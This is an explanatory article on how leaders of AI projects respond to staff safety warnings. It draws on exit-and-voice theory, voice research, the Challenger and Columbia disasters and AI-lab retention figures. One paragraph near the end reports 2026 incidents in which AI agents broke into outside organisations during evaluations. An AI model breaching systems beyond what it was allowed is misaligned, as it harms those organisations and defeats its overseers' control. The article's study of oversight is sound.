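# How organisations respond to researchers who raise alarms about AI projects, and how they can keep them

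## What can a leader do when a researcher raises an alarm?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) employ researchers whose job includes finding out whether a system is dangerous. Sometimes a researcher tells the people in charge that a system is dangerous, or that nobody has checked well enough to know. An alarm, or warning, is a statement by someone inside an organisation that a project is or may become dangerous. Scholars of organisations have worked for more than fifty years on how leaders should respond to alarms, and nuclear regulators and space agencies have written procedures for it. The problem matters particularly at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, because they depend on researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, some of whom believe that a mistake could harm people far outside the company.

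### One warning, five responses

Suppose a company has trained a new model and planned three weeks of evaluations, or structured tests, to find out whether it can break into computer networks without human help. When a rival announces a competing product, the company stops the tests after eight days and sets the release for the following Thursday. An evaluation researcher writes to the head of the project that the model should not be released, because the company dropped the longest tasks, which are the ones where she would expect a dangerous ability to appear.

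The head of the project can punish the researcher. He could take her off the release team, tell her colleagues that she is difficult to work with, or let a promised promotion lapse. She and everyone who knew about her message would see her position worsen soon after she sent it, but she might never be able to prove the connection.

A leader can also dismiss the warning, setting it aside without examining it. The researcher gets no reply, or a generic one, such as a line saying the team is comfortable with the testing.

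Third, the leader may listen without acting. He gives the researcher an hour, takes notes and sincerely thanks her. On Thursday the model launches on schedule, and nobody tells her what became of her points. The meeting probably felt much better than a brush-off, but a week later she knows no more than if he had ignored her, and she is likely to expect less of the next meeting.

He can instead ask which tasks the company dropped, have someone go through the results of the first eight days, and write back with a decision and his reasons. He may reply that the release will go ahead because the model failed even the short tasks by a wide margin. She has lost the argument, but she can see which of her claims he checked and what she would have to show to prove him wrong.

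Finally, the leader can change the plan by delaying the release or shipping the model without access to network tools. The researcher can easily see the change, but the reason for it is harder to see. The reason matters because her colleagues learn from it what changes decisions. They learn that evidence does if he delayed because the evidence supported her, but they learn that a job offer does if he delayed only to stop her resigning.

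*Engaging* with an alarm means examining it, giving a reasoned answer, and changing the plan if the warning holds up. The leader does not have to agree.

### Three kinds of alarm

How he should answer depends on what she is claiming, and her message could carry three quite different claims.

If company policy requires three full weeks of testing before a model is released, a researcher who objects that testing stopped after eight days is reporting a broken rule. The leader can confirm this in an afternoon by reading the policy and checking the dates. The leader's own view of the model's risk, including whether eight days was enough, does not matter yet, because the rule exists to keep that judgement away from people with a release date to meet. Either the tests resume, or someone with the authority to grant an exception does so in writing.

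Now suppose the policy lets the head of a project stop testing early when the first results look harmless. Nobody has broken a rule, but he and the researcher disagree about what eight days of results show. He thinks a model that fails short tasks will fail long ones, while she thinks longer tasks give the model time to recover from its errors. Reading the policy won't settle this disagreement about risk, but more evidence might. He could run a few of the dropped tasks over a weekend, ask an evaluator from another project to read both arguments, or ask the researcher to say in advance which result would reassure her.

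She might also still object after three weeks of clean results, because she thinks no company should be building models of this kind. Her objection would then be to the project itself, and offering her more tests would be slightly dishonest, since neither of them expects the results to change her mind. He can explain plainly why the company is building the model, who made that decision and whether they would reconsider it. He might also offer her other work that she can support, though she may leave even if he answers her well.

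Warnings often mix these claims, so a leader can easily answer the wrong one. Under pressure, a leader may mistake a report of a broken rule for a difference of opinion. A leader may also mistake a specific doubt about eight days of data for general hostility to the project, though a researcher who dislikes the whole project can still be right about the dates.

### Why people speak up, and why they leave

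The standard account of a researcher's options comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it from within, which he called voice.

Exit and voice carry different information. Lowenstein (2025), writing about Hirschman, gives the example of a diner with an overcooked hamburger. If she tells the waitress, the message is clear, though the waitress may ignore it. If she simply stops coming, the owner cannot tell whether the hamburger or something else drove her away. Exit also rules out voice afterwards, whereas someone who has complained can still leave. At an AI company, the head of a project can learn from an evaluator's message which tests are missing, but if she just resigns, he learns only that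 he has lost an evaluator.

What makes a person speak first? A little arithmetic helps, though the notation is a simplification and not Hirschman's own. Let *x* be what leaving is worth to the researcher, *b* what it would be worth to stay on a project that had fixed the problem, *p* the chance that speaking up gets it fixed, and *c* what speaking up costs her in effort and risk. If she speaks and fails, she can still leave. Speaking first is therefore worth *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *x* − *c*, against *x* for leaving at once. It is the better choice when

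*p* × (*b* − *x*) > *c*.

Suppose *b* is 10, *p* is 0.3 and *c* is 1. With a mediocre outside offer (*x* = 2), the left side is 2.4 and she speaks up. If a rival makes her an excellent offer (*x* = 8), the left side is 0.6 and she leaves without speaking up. Easy exit weakens voice because the better her alternative is, the less she gains from fixing problems where she is.

Hirschman's own example was the Nigerian railway, which failed to improve despite competition from lorries. The most demanding customers, who would have complained the loudest, switched to lorries, and public money softened the loss of revenue. A safety team could decline in the same way if the members who care most about testing are the first to leave.

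Loyalty works against this. Hirschman used the word to mean an attachment that makes leaving feel like a loss. In the example, if that loss takes 3 off the value of the rival's offer, *x* drops from 8 to 5, the left side rises to 1.5, and she speaks after all. Hirschman wrote that "loyalty holds exit at bay", and the delay gives the organisation time to respond. But a loyal researcher who has spoken several times without effect will lower her estimate of *p*, and eventually leaving will look better than speaking. Whether ignored staff do leave more often is an empirical question.

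Easy exit can also encourage a researcher to speak, because a leader has more reason to listen to someone who could leave. If the rival's offer raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.6, the left side is 1.2 even with *x* at 8, and she speaks. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this as a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Exit causes losses, and leaders may be able to prevent it by choosing a different policy. Voice is burdensome too, but it gives members a share of what the two sides gain by avoiding exit. So the possibility of exit can make voice effective, but a very attractive exit can make voice hardly worth the trouble. Which effect is larger depends on the person and the offer.

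Hirschman's discussion of public goods and public evils also applies to safety researchers. Unlike a diner who changes restaurants, a researcher who thinks a model could endanger the public would still be exposed to that danger after resigning. Leaving is therefore worth less to her, and she may keep arguing long after someone with an ordinary grievance would have left.

### Why AI researchers can leave easily

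The outside offers are real. The best machine-learning researchers are in extremely short supply, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), and the hiring contest of 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those sums go to a tiny group that probably doesn't include the evaluation researcher in the invented case, but her skills are scarce too. METR, a non-profit of about 35 people that tests models from the large AI companies, was offering salaries of up to $503,000 in August 2026 and still could not find enough staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Business Insider report. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that a shortage of people, not money, limited its growth.

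Researchers routinely move between rival AI companies. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Besides pay, researchers at these companies cite access to computing power, freedom to follow their own technical approach, and influence over what the company builds. Because researchers want that influence, a leader who ignores a researcher's warnings may lose her to a rival that will listen. Anthropic itself began with such a departure, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found it. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* reports that he later called arguing with someone else's vision "incredibly unproductive".

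Exame notes that frequent departures delay projects and unsettle the people who stay, and that companies end up paying repeatedly for the same few researchers. Some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over part of their work, and want to secure their finances first.

Being scarce seems to give researchers more influence when they speak up, as well as making it easier for them to leave. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also told Curi that they had helped to move the company away from resisting regulation, though they may not be the best judges of their own influence. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the company bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology.

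### Psychological safety

The cost of speaking, *c* in the arithmetic above, depends a good deal on what the researcher thinks will happen to her afterwards. The usual term for this, team psychological safety, comes from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), which defines it as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members trust that the others will not embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. People usually take this belief, or its absence, for granted without discussing it.

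Edmondson studied 51 work teams at a furniture manufacturer. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and talking about mistakes, and teams that did more of this tended to perform better. These are correlations from a single company whose work is very different from testing AI models. They give a leader some reason to care about psychological safety, but they do not measure its effect on a safety team.

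Psychological safety is easily misunderstood, and Edmondson and her colleague Michaela Kerrissey have since listed things it does not mean, in an article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Leaders should consider everyone's input, but they need not agree with it. Debates may be uncomfortable, and nobody is protected from layoffs. A policy cannot make people believe that speaking up is safe, so a company's written promise not to punish people who report concerns is at best a start. Psychological safety also solves only part of the problem, because a researcher who is sure that nobody will punish her may be equally sure that nobody will act on her concern.

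### Why a leader might hesitate

The researcher may be wrong, so it is unfair to treat every hesitation by a leader as cowardice or greed. The long tasks might have shown nothing, and she can't know because nobody ran them. If the head of the project stopped for every warning, anyone on the staff could halt a release by objecting to it.

Delay costs something even when the warning is right. Customers wait and a competitor gains ground, possibly one that tests less. Further testing also uses up evaluators, who are exactly the people the industry lacks. Yielding to staff can have a price outside the company too. Policymakers in Washington have complained that AI companies oppose a proposal one month and support it the next, and one source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. (A White House official, on the other hand, called the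 company an incredible partner.)

Staff may also disagree with each other. In the invented case, the colleague who ran the first eight days of tests might think eight days was plenty, and might know the model better than the researcher who wrote the message. The head of the project cannot settle this by deciding to listen to researchers, because they are telling him opposite things. Whether he delays the release or goes ahead, he owes his reasons to the one who disagreed.

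## Why do leaders dismiss warnings that deserve a hearing?

Delay is expensive and experts disagree, so a leader may have good reasons to reject a warning, but these don't justify rejecting it without examining it. The head of the project in the invented case could have spent an hour on the list of dropped tasks and still released the model on Thursday. Management researchers have tried to explain why leaders skip this kind of review, and investigators of two space shuttle accidents have described in detail how managers came to do so.

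### Threat to the manager

A warning about a project is usually also a criticism of somebody's decision. An evaluator who writes that testing stopped too early is telling whoever stopped it that they made a mistake. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) compared how managers react to challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, and to supportive voice, which defends one.

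Burris ran three studies, which the Institute for Public Relations summarises in *Upward Communication*. In the first, which used ratings from 281 restaurants, people got worse performance ratings the more often they challenged existing practice, and better ones if they defended it. This alone doesn't show that managers are biased, because poor performers may complain more. So in the second study, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported the current way of doing things. They rated the challengers as less loyal, more threatening and worse at their jobs, and were less willing to take up their ideas. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned the supply of a new music department for a small bookshop chain, and those who challenged again got lower ratings and less support for their ideas.

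Students playing managers have no career at stake, and 45 readers of a scenario is a small sample. But the experiments and the restaurant research have different weaknesses and still agree, which makes the result fairly believable. It also suggests how one dismissal can lead to another. If the evaluator's first message makes her look disloyal, skimming her second may seem sensible to the head of the project.

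Leaders may receive alarms less well than other challenges. Researchers distinguish promotive voice, which proposes an improvement, from prohibitive voice, which objects to a practice or points out a risk. Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, pooled earlier studies and found that people who made more suggestions tended to have higher job performance, while people who raised more problems tended to have lower performance. The correlation fits three explanations: managers may be giving lower ratings to people who bring bad news, raising problems may take time and energy away from other work, or people who are struggling may see more problems.

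Managers who doubt their own ability can find input from staff threatening. In their 2014 paper *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel studied managerial self-efficacy, or managers' confidence that they can do what their role demands. In a field study, managers with less of this confidence asked their staff for input less often, and their staff spoke up less. They then tested causation in an experiment by making some participants feel less capable as managers. Those participants asked for less input, gave harsher judgments of an employee who spoke up and were less inclined to act on the employee's proposals. Defensiveness accounted for the effect. If the finding carries over to AI companies, it would probably apply to managers promoted above specialists who understand the model better than they do.

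*Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) studied 7,578 employees and their 335 general managers in a restaurant chain, and found that employees did well when they and their managers agreed that they spoke up a lot. So the problem may be less that employees speak up than that their managers don't register it. A good personal relationship is apparently not enough to fix this. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study whose researchers expected managers to be more receptive to warnings from staff they were close to, but found that they were not.

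### Challenger and the burden of proof

Even a confident, well-meaning manager may ask the wrong question about a warning, so wounded pride can't explain every dismissal. The best-known case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission, usually called the Rogers Commission, published its investigation that June.

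Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints between segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. The design did not allow for the gas to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and again after later flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to playing Russian roulette and deciding, after surviving one round, that the next must be less dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to a departure from the design because it has not yet caused a disaster.

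In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (about 12°C), the coldest so far, and soot leaked past the first seal. That July a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his vice president in writing that the company could lose a flight and its crew unless it put a team on the joint at once. Thiokol set up a team, but its members complained that they could not get the support they needed.

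On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA managers on a conference call that they should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. The managers objected strongly, pointing out that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch. One said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

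Thiokol's people then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again. The senior executive in the room told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives decided among themselves to recommend the launch, and the company rejoined the call to say so. The NASA officials with the final say did not know that the engineers had objected.

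Boisjoly told the Commission that the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. The reversal mattered because the evidence was thin. Suppose everyone on the call had put the chance of a joint failing at one in ten. That estimate would stop the launch if NASA had to be 99 per cent sure of safety, but allow it if the engineers had to show that failure was more likely than not. The decision would change without anyone lying or changing their mind about the joint. The head of the project in the invented case makes the same switch if he asks the evaluator to prove that the model can break into networks, having just cancelled the tests that might have shown it.

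Challenger also shows why asking for proof is a poor substitute for examining a warning. NASA managers noticed a weakness in the engineers' case, which was that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damage, and the Commission later added the flights without any. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damaged O-rings, compared with all four of the colder flights. Someone who had asked for data on the undamaged flights, instead of a better argument, would have found the warning much stronger than the engineers had made it sound.

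### Columbia and the missing pictures

Seventeen years later, NASA managers reversed the burden of proof again. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact the next day on film from the launch cameras, but the pictures were too poor to show whether the foam had damaged the wing.

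Foam had been coming off since the first shuttle flight, although the design requirements prohibited it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that managers had come to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem to fix between flights. As with the O-rings, they were reassured because earlier flights had survived the problem.

Engineers wanted better pictures of Columbia's wing, which military telescopes or satellites might have supplied. The Board counted three separate requests. One manager began to approach the Defense Department, but Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. None of those she asked knew of one, and she ended the effort on 22 January. The engineers assessing the damage learned that they would have to show a mandatory need, but they could hardly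 do so without the pictures they needed to find out how bad the damage was. Hot gas entered the wing when Columbia returned on 1 February, and seven more astronauts died.

Ham had also said at a meeting that there was not much anyone could do about foam damage during the flight. The thought is understandable, since looking seems pointless if nothing can follow from it. But nobody had tested the belief that nothing could follow. The Board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but might have been feasible had NASA understood the damage early enough. (NASA has since written rules that give dissenting engineers a formal route upwards.)

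### Launch dates and investors

Managers made both shuttle decisions under time pressure. Challenger's launch had already been delayed several times. In 2003 managers were trying to launch a part of the International Space Station by February 2004, and the Board found that this deadline had affected how they thought about foam. If they had declared foam a threat to the spacecraft, they would have had to solve the problem before flying again.

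Schedule pressure could have influenced both sets of managers even if neither valued a schedule above seven lives. A delay has certain and immediate consequences for which the leader is held responsible, while a disaster is only possible, may come much later, and would mostly harm other people. At an AI company, the leader may have promised investors a product by a certain quarter, and he will have to explain a missed date to them in person. Nobody will ask him to explain an accident he prevented by waiting. A leader under this pressure is likely to find weaknesses in a warning faster than in the case for launching, and to believe sincerely that he is weighing both.

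### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

AI companies can also argue, as the shuttle managers could not, that a careful company makes the world more dangerous by holding back, because a less careful rival will build the same system anyway. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because someone with no interest in money could hold it.

Suppose the careful company's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, the rival's has a 5 per cent chance, and customers will adopt only the first to be released. If the careful company stops, the public's risk rises from 2 to 5 per cent, so a leader who cares only about public safety should release the model. The leader can add that a company near the front of the field gets to study the most capable models, attracts researchers who want to make them safer and has some influence over what governments require. A company that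 drops out loses these advantages, and its rival faces less pressure to test carefully.

On those assumptions the argument is sound, and it may well justify being in the business at all. But it has little bearing on the evaluator's message, because she asked only for the remaining thirteen days of a three-week test, not for the company to drop out. To refuse her on these grounds, the head of the project would have to believe that a thirteen-day delay will lose the market to the rival. He could also release the model without access to network tools, which would let the company keep competing.

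The 2 per cent is also a problem because it is the number she disputes. If the dropped tasks would have shown that the model can break into networks, the true figure might be 8 per cent, and the careful company would then be the more dangerous one. The company can claim to be careful only if it examines warnings like hers, so a leader who uses that claim to dismiss her undermines it.

The two products also may not replace each other. If customers use both, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or about 6.9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if only the rival releases, so the careful company has added to the risk. Whether an AI model displaces its rivals or is used alongside them depends on the market, and claims about it need evidence.

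Leaders should be suspicious of the argument for dismissing a warning mainly because it applies equally well to warnings that are right and warnings that are wrong, so it can't help them tell the two apart.

### Why leaders stop hearing warnings

All of this applies only to warnings that reach the leader, and many never do. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) proposed a model of how staff throughout an organisation come to withhold what they know about problems. They attribute this silence partly to top managers' fear of negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and partly to managers' rarely stated beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

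These beliefs affect how managers interpret objections. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the article, Morrison and Milliken give the example of staff who object to a planned change. Managers may assume that the staff feel personally threatened or have misunderstood the plan, and so never consider that the plan might be bad. The leader of an AI project can dismiss a warning in the same way, by deciding that the evaluator who raised it is anxious by temperament.

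Staff watch what happens when someone speaks up and draw conclusions together, often from poor information. If someone speaks up and then misses an expected promotion, colleagues may decide that speaking up was the reason, and the story will spread even if they are wrong. If management ignores a few comments on one policy, people may conclude that it ignores everything. Eventually fewer of them speak up, and top managers, Morrison and Milliken write, "may interpret silence as signaling consensus and success".

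For example, when the engineers' request for pictures of Columbia was refused, one of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it to his superiors.

Morrison and Milliken's model is a theory rather than an empirical test, but silence does seem to be common. They report that 85 per cent of the working business students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. The University of Texas at Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) mentions research by James Detert at a very large multinational, where only 51 per cent of employees said they felt safe speaking up most of the time.

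Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, tested whether a manager's behaviour affects how often employees speak up. They surveyed 3,149 crew members in a restaurant chain about how open their general manager was to ideas and how often they spoke up, then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Openness predicted speaking up more consistently than an inspirational leadership style did, and it worked largely by making people feel safe. It had a larger effect on stronger performers, so a manager who seems closed to ideas may be missing the warnings he would most like to have.

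Leaders' behaviour had a small effect on how much staff spoke up. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* reports that it accounted for an extra 6 per cent of the variation among the crew, and for 2 per cent among the shift managers once Detert and Burris allowed for how much those managers had spoken up before. The crew also rated both their managers and themselves, which can inflate a correlation. Detert and Burris suspected that the effect would be larger in jobs that people can't easily leave, since restaurant staff can take their skills to "the store down the street". AI researchers can too, at far higher pay, so it would be unwise to assume that openness matters much more to them.

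The less likely staff are to report a problem, the less their silence should reassure a leader. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and that nobody raises false alarms. In a company where staff would report such a problem nine times in ten, silence lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. In a company where they would report it only two times in ten, the chance after silence is still about 8 per cent. The leader of the second company has learned almost nothing from the silence, but may feel just as reassured as the leader of the first.

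He may also not know that he runs the second company. Ethan Burris told the University of Texas at Austin that many managers think treating staff with respect and keeping an open door should be enough to earn their trust. His research suggested that staff need managers to ask them directly for their views and then show them what came of it.

### The warnings nobody remembers

The warnings before the Challenger and Columbia disasters are famous because they were right. When an engineer objects, a manager overrules her and the flight lands safely, no commission investigates, even if the manager examined her point and answered it well. A reader who knows only the disasters will overestimate how often dismissed warnings turn out to be true, and will forget that the managers could not know the outcome.

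Hindsight weakens some criticisms of the shuttle managers much more than others. The O-ring failure looks more predictable now than it did that evening, when the data were confusing and the engineers had not presented them well. But the officials making the final decision should have heard about the objection, and managers should have asked the engineers why they wanted pictures before ending the search for them. Both omissions would have been mistakes even if the shuttles had landed safely. The experiments on managers avoid the problem of hindsight because they measure how people react to a challenge before anyone knows whether it is right. They don't show how often challengers in real companies are right.

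The same caution applies to the AI incidents of 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. As of early October 2026, no reliable public account shows that staff at either company warned about these intrusions beforehand, so it is too early to compare either case to Boisjoly's ignored warning. METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack examined how the agents behaved, not what employees had told their managers. Employees may have warned their managers and been ignored, or nobody may have foreseen the intrusions, and these two failures would call for different remedies.

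## Does being ignored make people leave?

A leader who dismisses a warning may lose both the information in it and the person who raised it. The theory of exit and voice predicts that ignored researchers will eventually leave, but it is harder to establish whether people behave this way. Most of the evidence comes from restaurants, factories, schools and laboratory experiments. It suggests that ignored staff leave more often, but one large field experiment found that people stayed longer after merely being asked for their views.

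### Restaurants where voice went with exit

In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (2013), McClean, Burris and Detert compared how much staff spoke up at each of 136 restaurants with how many of them left, using data collected over two periods. Speaking up more was associated with higher turnover in some restaurants and lower turnover in others.

Speaking up was associated with higher turnover where the management team had little appetite for change, little part in decisions, or little access to the organisation's resources. It was associated with lower turnover where managers scored high on any of these. Managers with little appetite for change are unwilling to act, while those who lack influence or resources are unable to.

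AI companies should probably worry about the second problem as much as the first. The evaluator's immediate manager may agree with everything in her message but have no say over Thursday's release. If the restaurant result also holds at AI companies, a company could teach its managers to listen well and still lose evaluators because those managers can't change the release date.

The study's obvious weakness is that a badly run restaurant will produce both complaints and resignations. A manager with money and authority can fix the kitchen, so people who work for other managers may leave because the kitchen stays unfixed, rather than because they feel ignored. McClean and her colleagues also compared whole restaurants, so their result can't show that the people who spoke up were the ones who left. Not all turnover is voluntary, either. In *When Voice Matters*, a review of research on voice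 since 1970, Bashshur and Oc (2015) point out that managers may get rid of someone who constantly challenges them.

### Finding out that nobody will act

Why would more voice go with more exit? One explanation is that people find out what sort of leader they have by speaking up.

Suppose the evaluator does not know whether the head of the project is responsive and acts on 60 per cent of warnings, or unresponsive and acts on 10 per cent. She thinks the two equally likely, so her estimate of *p*, the chance that speaking up works, starts at 0.35. If her first warning changes nothing, she will think he is more likely to be unresponsive, and her estimate will fall to about 0.25. After a second failure, it will fall to about 0.18.

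In the earlier example, a fixed project was worth 10 to her, the rival's offer was worth 5 after accounting for her loyalty, and speaking up cost 1. Speaking up is therefore worthwhile only while *p* is above 0.2, so she would speak twice and then leave. If her first warning had changed the plan, *p* would have risen to about 0.53. For a colleague who never raised a concern and heard nothing about her attempts, *p* would still be 0.35.

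The calculation is too crude because it treats all unchanged plans alike. If the head of the project checked her claim and explained why he rejected it, she has learned that he looks into warnings, and she has less reason to expect future warnings to fail when she is right. She should therefore be less likely to leave after a reasoned refusal than after silence.

Groups seem to go through something similar. Bashshur and Oc describe a 1999 study in which Dyck and Starke followed groups in conflict with their organisations. The members first waited loyally for things to improve, then spoke up, and left only when others ignored or resisted them. People who liked things as they were tolerated the dissenters at first, then defended the existing arrangements, and eventually might force the dissenters out. This sequence fits the idea that being ignored leads people to leave, though a conflict that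 was worsening for other reasons could produce the same sequence.

Some staff who cannot easily quit put in less effort and miss more days of work instead of speaking up or leaving. Researchers call this neglect. In a survey of more than 800 managers, those whose employers had broken their promises showed more exit, voice and neglect, and less loyalty. An AI company that promises three weeks of testing and delivers eight days might see all of these responses at once, from different people.

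### Having a say and getting an answer

Across many studies, people who have a say at work are somewhat less inclined to withdraw from it. Bashshur and Oc cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues, which found a corrected correlation of −0.24 between voice and withdrawal. Voice therefore accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in withdrawal, so whether people leave depends largely on other things. These studies usually measure whether people had an opportunity to speak. Bashshur and Oc complain that most research on voice does not examine whether anything changed afterwards, which is what a leader would want to know.

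Formal complaint procedures give some indirect evidence, because they usually oblige an employer to answer. *Voice Effects of Public Sector Unions on Turnover* found lower teacher turnover in New York State school districts with stronger grievance procedures. Strong unions may also win better pay, which keeps people too, but Bashshur and Oc report that in another study voice still helped to explain quit rates after the researchers controlled for pay. Formal representation may not be enough to keep people, however. In a natural experiment in Finland, putting workers' representatives on company boards had no effect on how many people left.

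Laboratory experiments come closer to isolating the effect of being ignored. In a series published in 1979, Folger and colleagues gave some participants a say and then did not act on it. Compared with people who had never had a say, these participants thought the decision fairer when the outcome was fair and less fair when it was unfair. Folger's team called the second result the frustration effect. Later experimenters found that people judged a procedure fairer if they could comment after the decision had been made than if they could not comment at all. In a 1996 study, people whose input was ignored produced 41 per cent less than people whose input led to action.

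So leaders get some credit just for listening, at least when people can accept the outcome. An evaluator who expects a dangerous model to reach the public within days is unlikely to accept it.

### A garment firm that only asked

The best evidence against a simple link between being ignored and leaving is a randomised trial at Shahi Exports, India's largest exporter of ready-made garments, described in *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2021). In May 2016, about 2,000 workers in 12 factories took a survey. On average, they expected their monthly pay to rise by about $23 in June, but it rose by about $6.

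The firm then invited roughly half of these workers, chosen at random, to answer confidential questions about their jobs, supervisors and pay, and told them it wanted to know how satisfied they were. Many complained, especially about wages. Over the next five months, the invited workers were 20 per cent less likely to quit than the others. By the end of November, the share who had left was two to three percentage points lower among those invited. The effect came mainly from the workers most disappointed by the pay rise.

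Managers did not see even a summary of the answers until the five months were over, so nobody could have acted on them before then. Asking was enough to reduce departures. The researchers estimated that the firm saved about twice the survey's cost on recruitment and training alone.

The average effect is a little fragile. Adhvaryu and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance, and the estimate became smaller and statistically insignificant when they did not control for workers' characteristics such as length of service. The stronger effect on disappointed workers was more robust.

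Even if the result is right, a leader can learn less from it about an evaluator than it seems. These workers had few other ways to complain, and may well have stayed because they now hoped for improvements. In terms of the arithmetic, the survey raised *p*, and nothing in the next five months clearly lowered it, because no worker could tell whether anyone had read the answers. The evaluator, by contrast, has made a specific claim about a release on a particular day, and she will find out on Thursday what became of it.

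### Pseudo-voice

A cynical reader of the Indian trial might conclude that leaders should ask for opinions and then do as they please. Organisational researchers use the term pseudo-voice for when managers invite staff to speak without intending to consider what they say. An operator in a textile printing factory complained that management always decided before asking for anyone's opinion.

Researchers tested the effects of pseudo-voice in a survey at a Dutch healthcare organisation, where 137 of 325 employees replied. The employees rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded what staff said, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their team. Those with more opportunity generally spoke up more, and those who spoke up more reported less conflict. But the link between opportunity and speaking up was weaker among employees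 who thought their manager disregarded staff more. Greater opportunity was linked to lower conflict through speaking up only among employees who rated disregard below about 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

The researchers suspected that quieter staff quarrel more because they dare not confront their manager and take out their frustration on each other, but they did not test this. Conflict may instead make people keep quiet, and a survey taken at one time in one organisation can't show which came first. The survey supports the claim that pseudo-voice makes people speak up less. It did not measure resignations, so it only indirectly supports the claim that pseudo-voice makes people leave.

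The researchers also asked managers the same questions. The 14 who replied rated their own disregard for staff input at 2.5 on average, while employees rated it at 2.1, so employees may have missed some pseudo-voice. An invitation to give input seems to work well as long as people believe in it. But leaders of AI projects may find it hard to keep up an insincere one, because they repeatedly make release decisions in front of the same colleagues, who can compare what was said with what happened.

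The opposite mistake is probably more common with decent managers. Staff may suspect pseudo-voice where there is none if nobody tells them how their input was used. A leader may think hard about the evaluator's points after their meeting, but if he never reports back, she can't easily tell whether he had already decided before it began. A short written answer would help if it included something he could only have known by checking.

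### How many people leave AI companies?

The most often quoted retention figures for AI companies come from SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm. It calculated that 80 per cent of employees at Anthropic were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. If employees left at a constant annual rate, Anthropic lost about 11 per cent of them a year and OpenAI about 18 per cent.

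The figures can't support a ranking of how well each company treats people who raise alarms. SignalFire took them from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so it excludes anyone who joined later. It also covers every kind of employee, not just researchers. In a later report, SignalFire (2026) found that human resources, finance and legal staff alone made up about a sixth of the workforce at six AI companies. That report did not update the comparison of retention by company. SignalFire also invests in AI start-ups and advises them on hiring, so it has a commercial interest in stories about which companies keep their staff.

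Retention rankings can change with the measure used. In August 2025, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported new SignalFire data that put Meta first among the large technology companies, with two engineers joining for each one who left. Three months earlier, Meta had come last of the four. Semafor also cautioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were so small and young that their retention was hard to assess.

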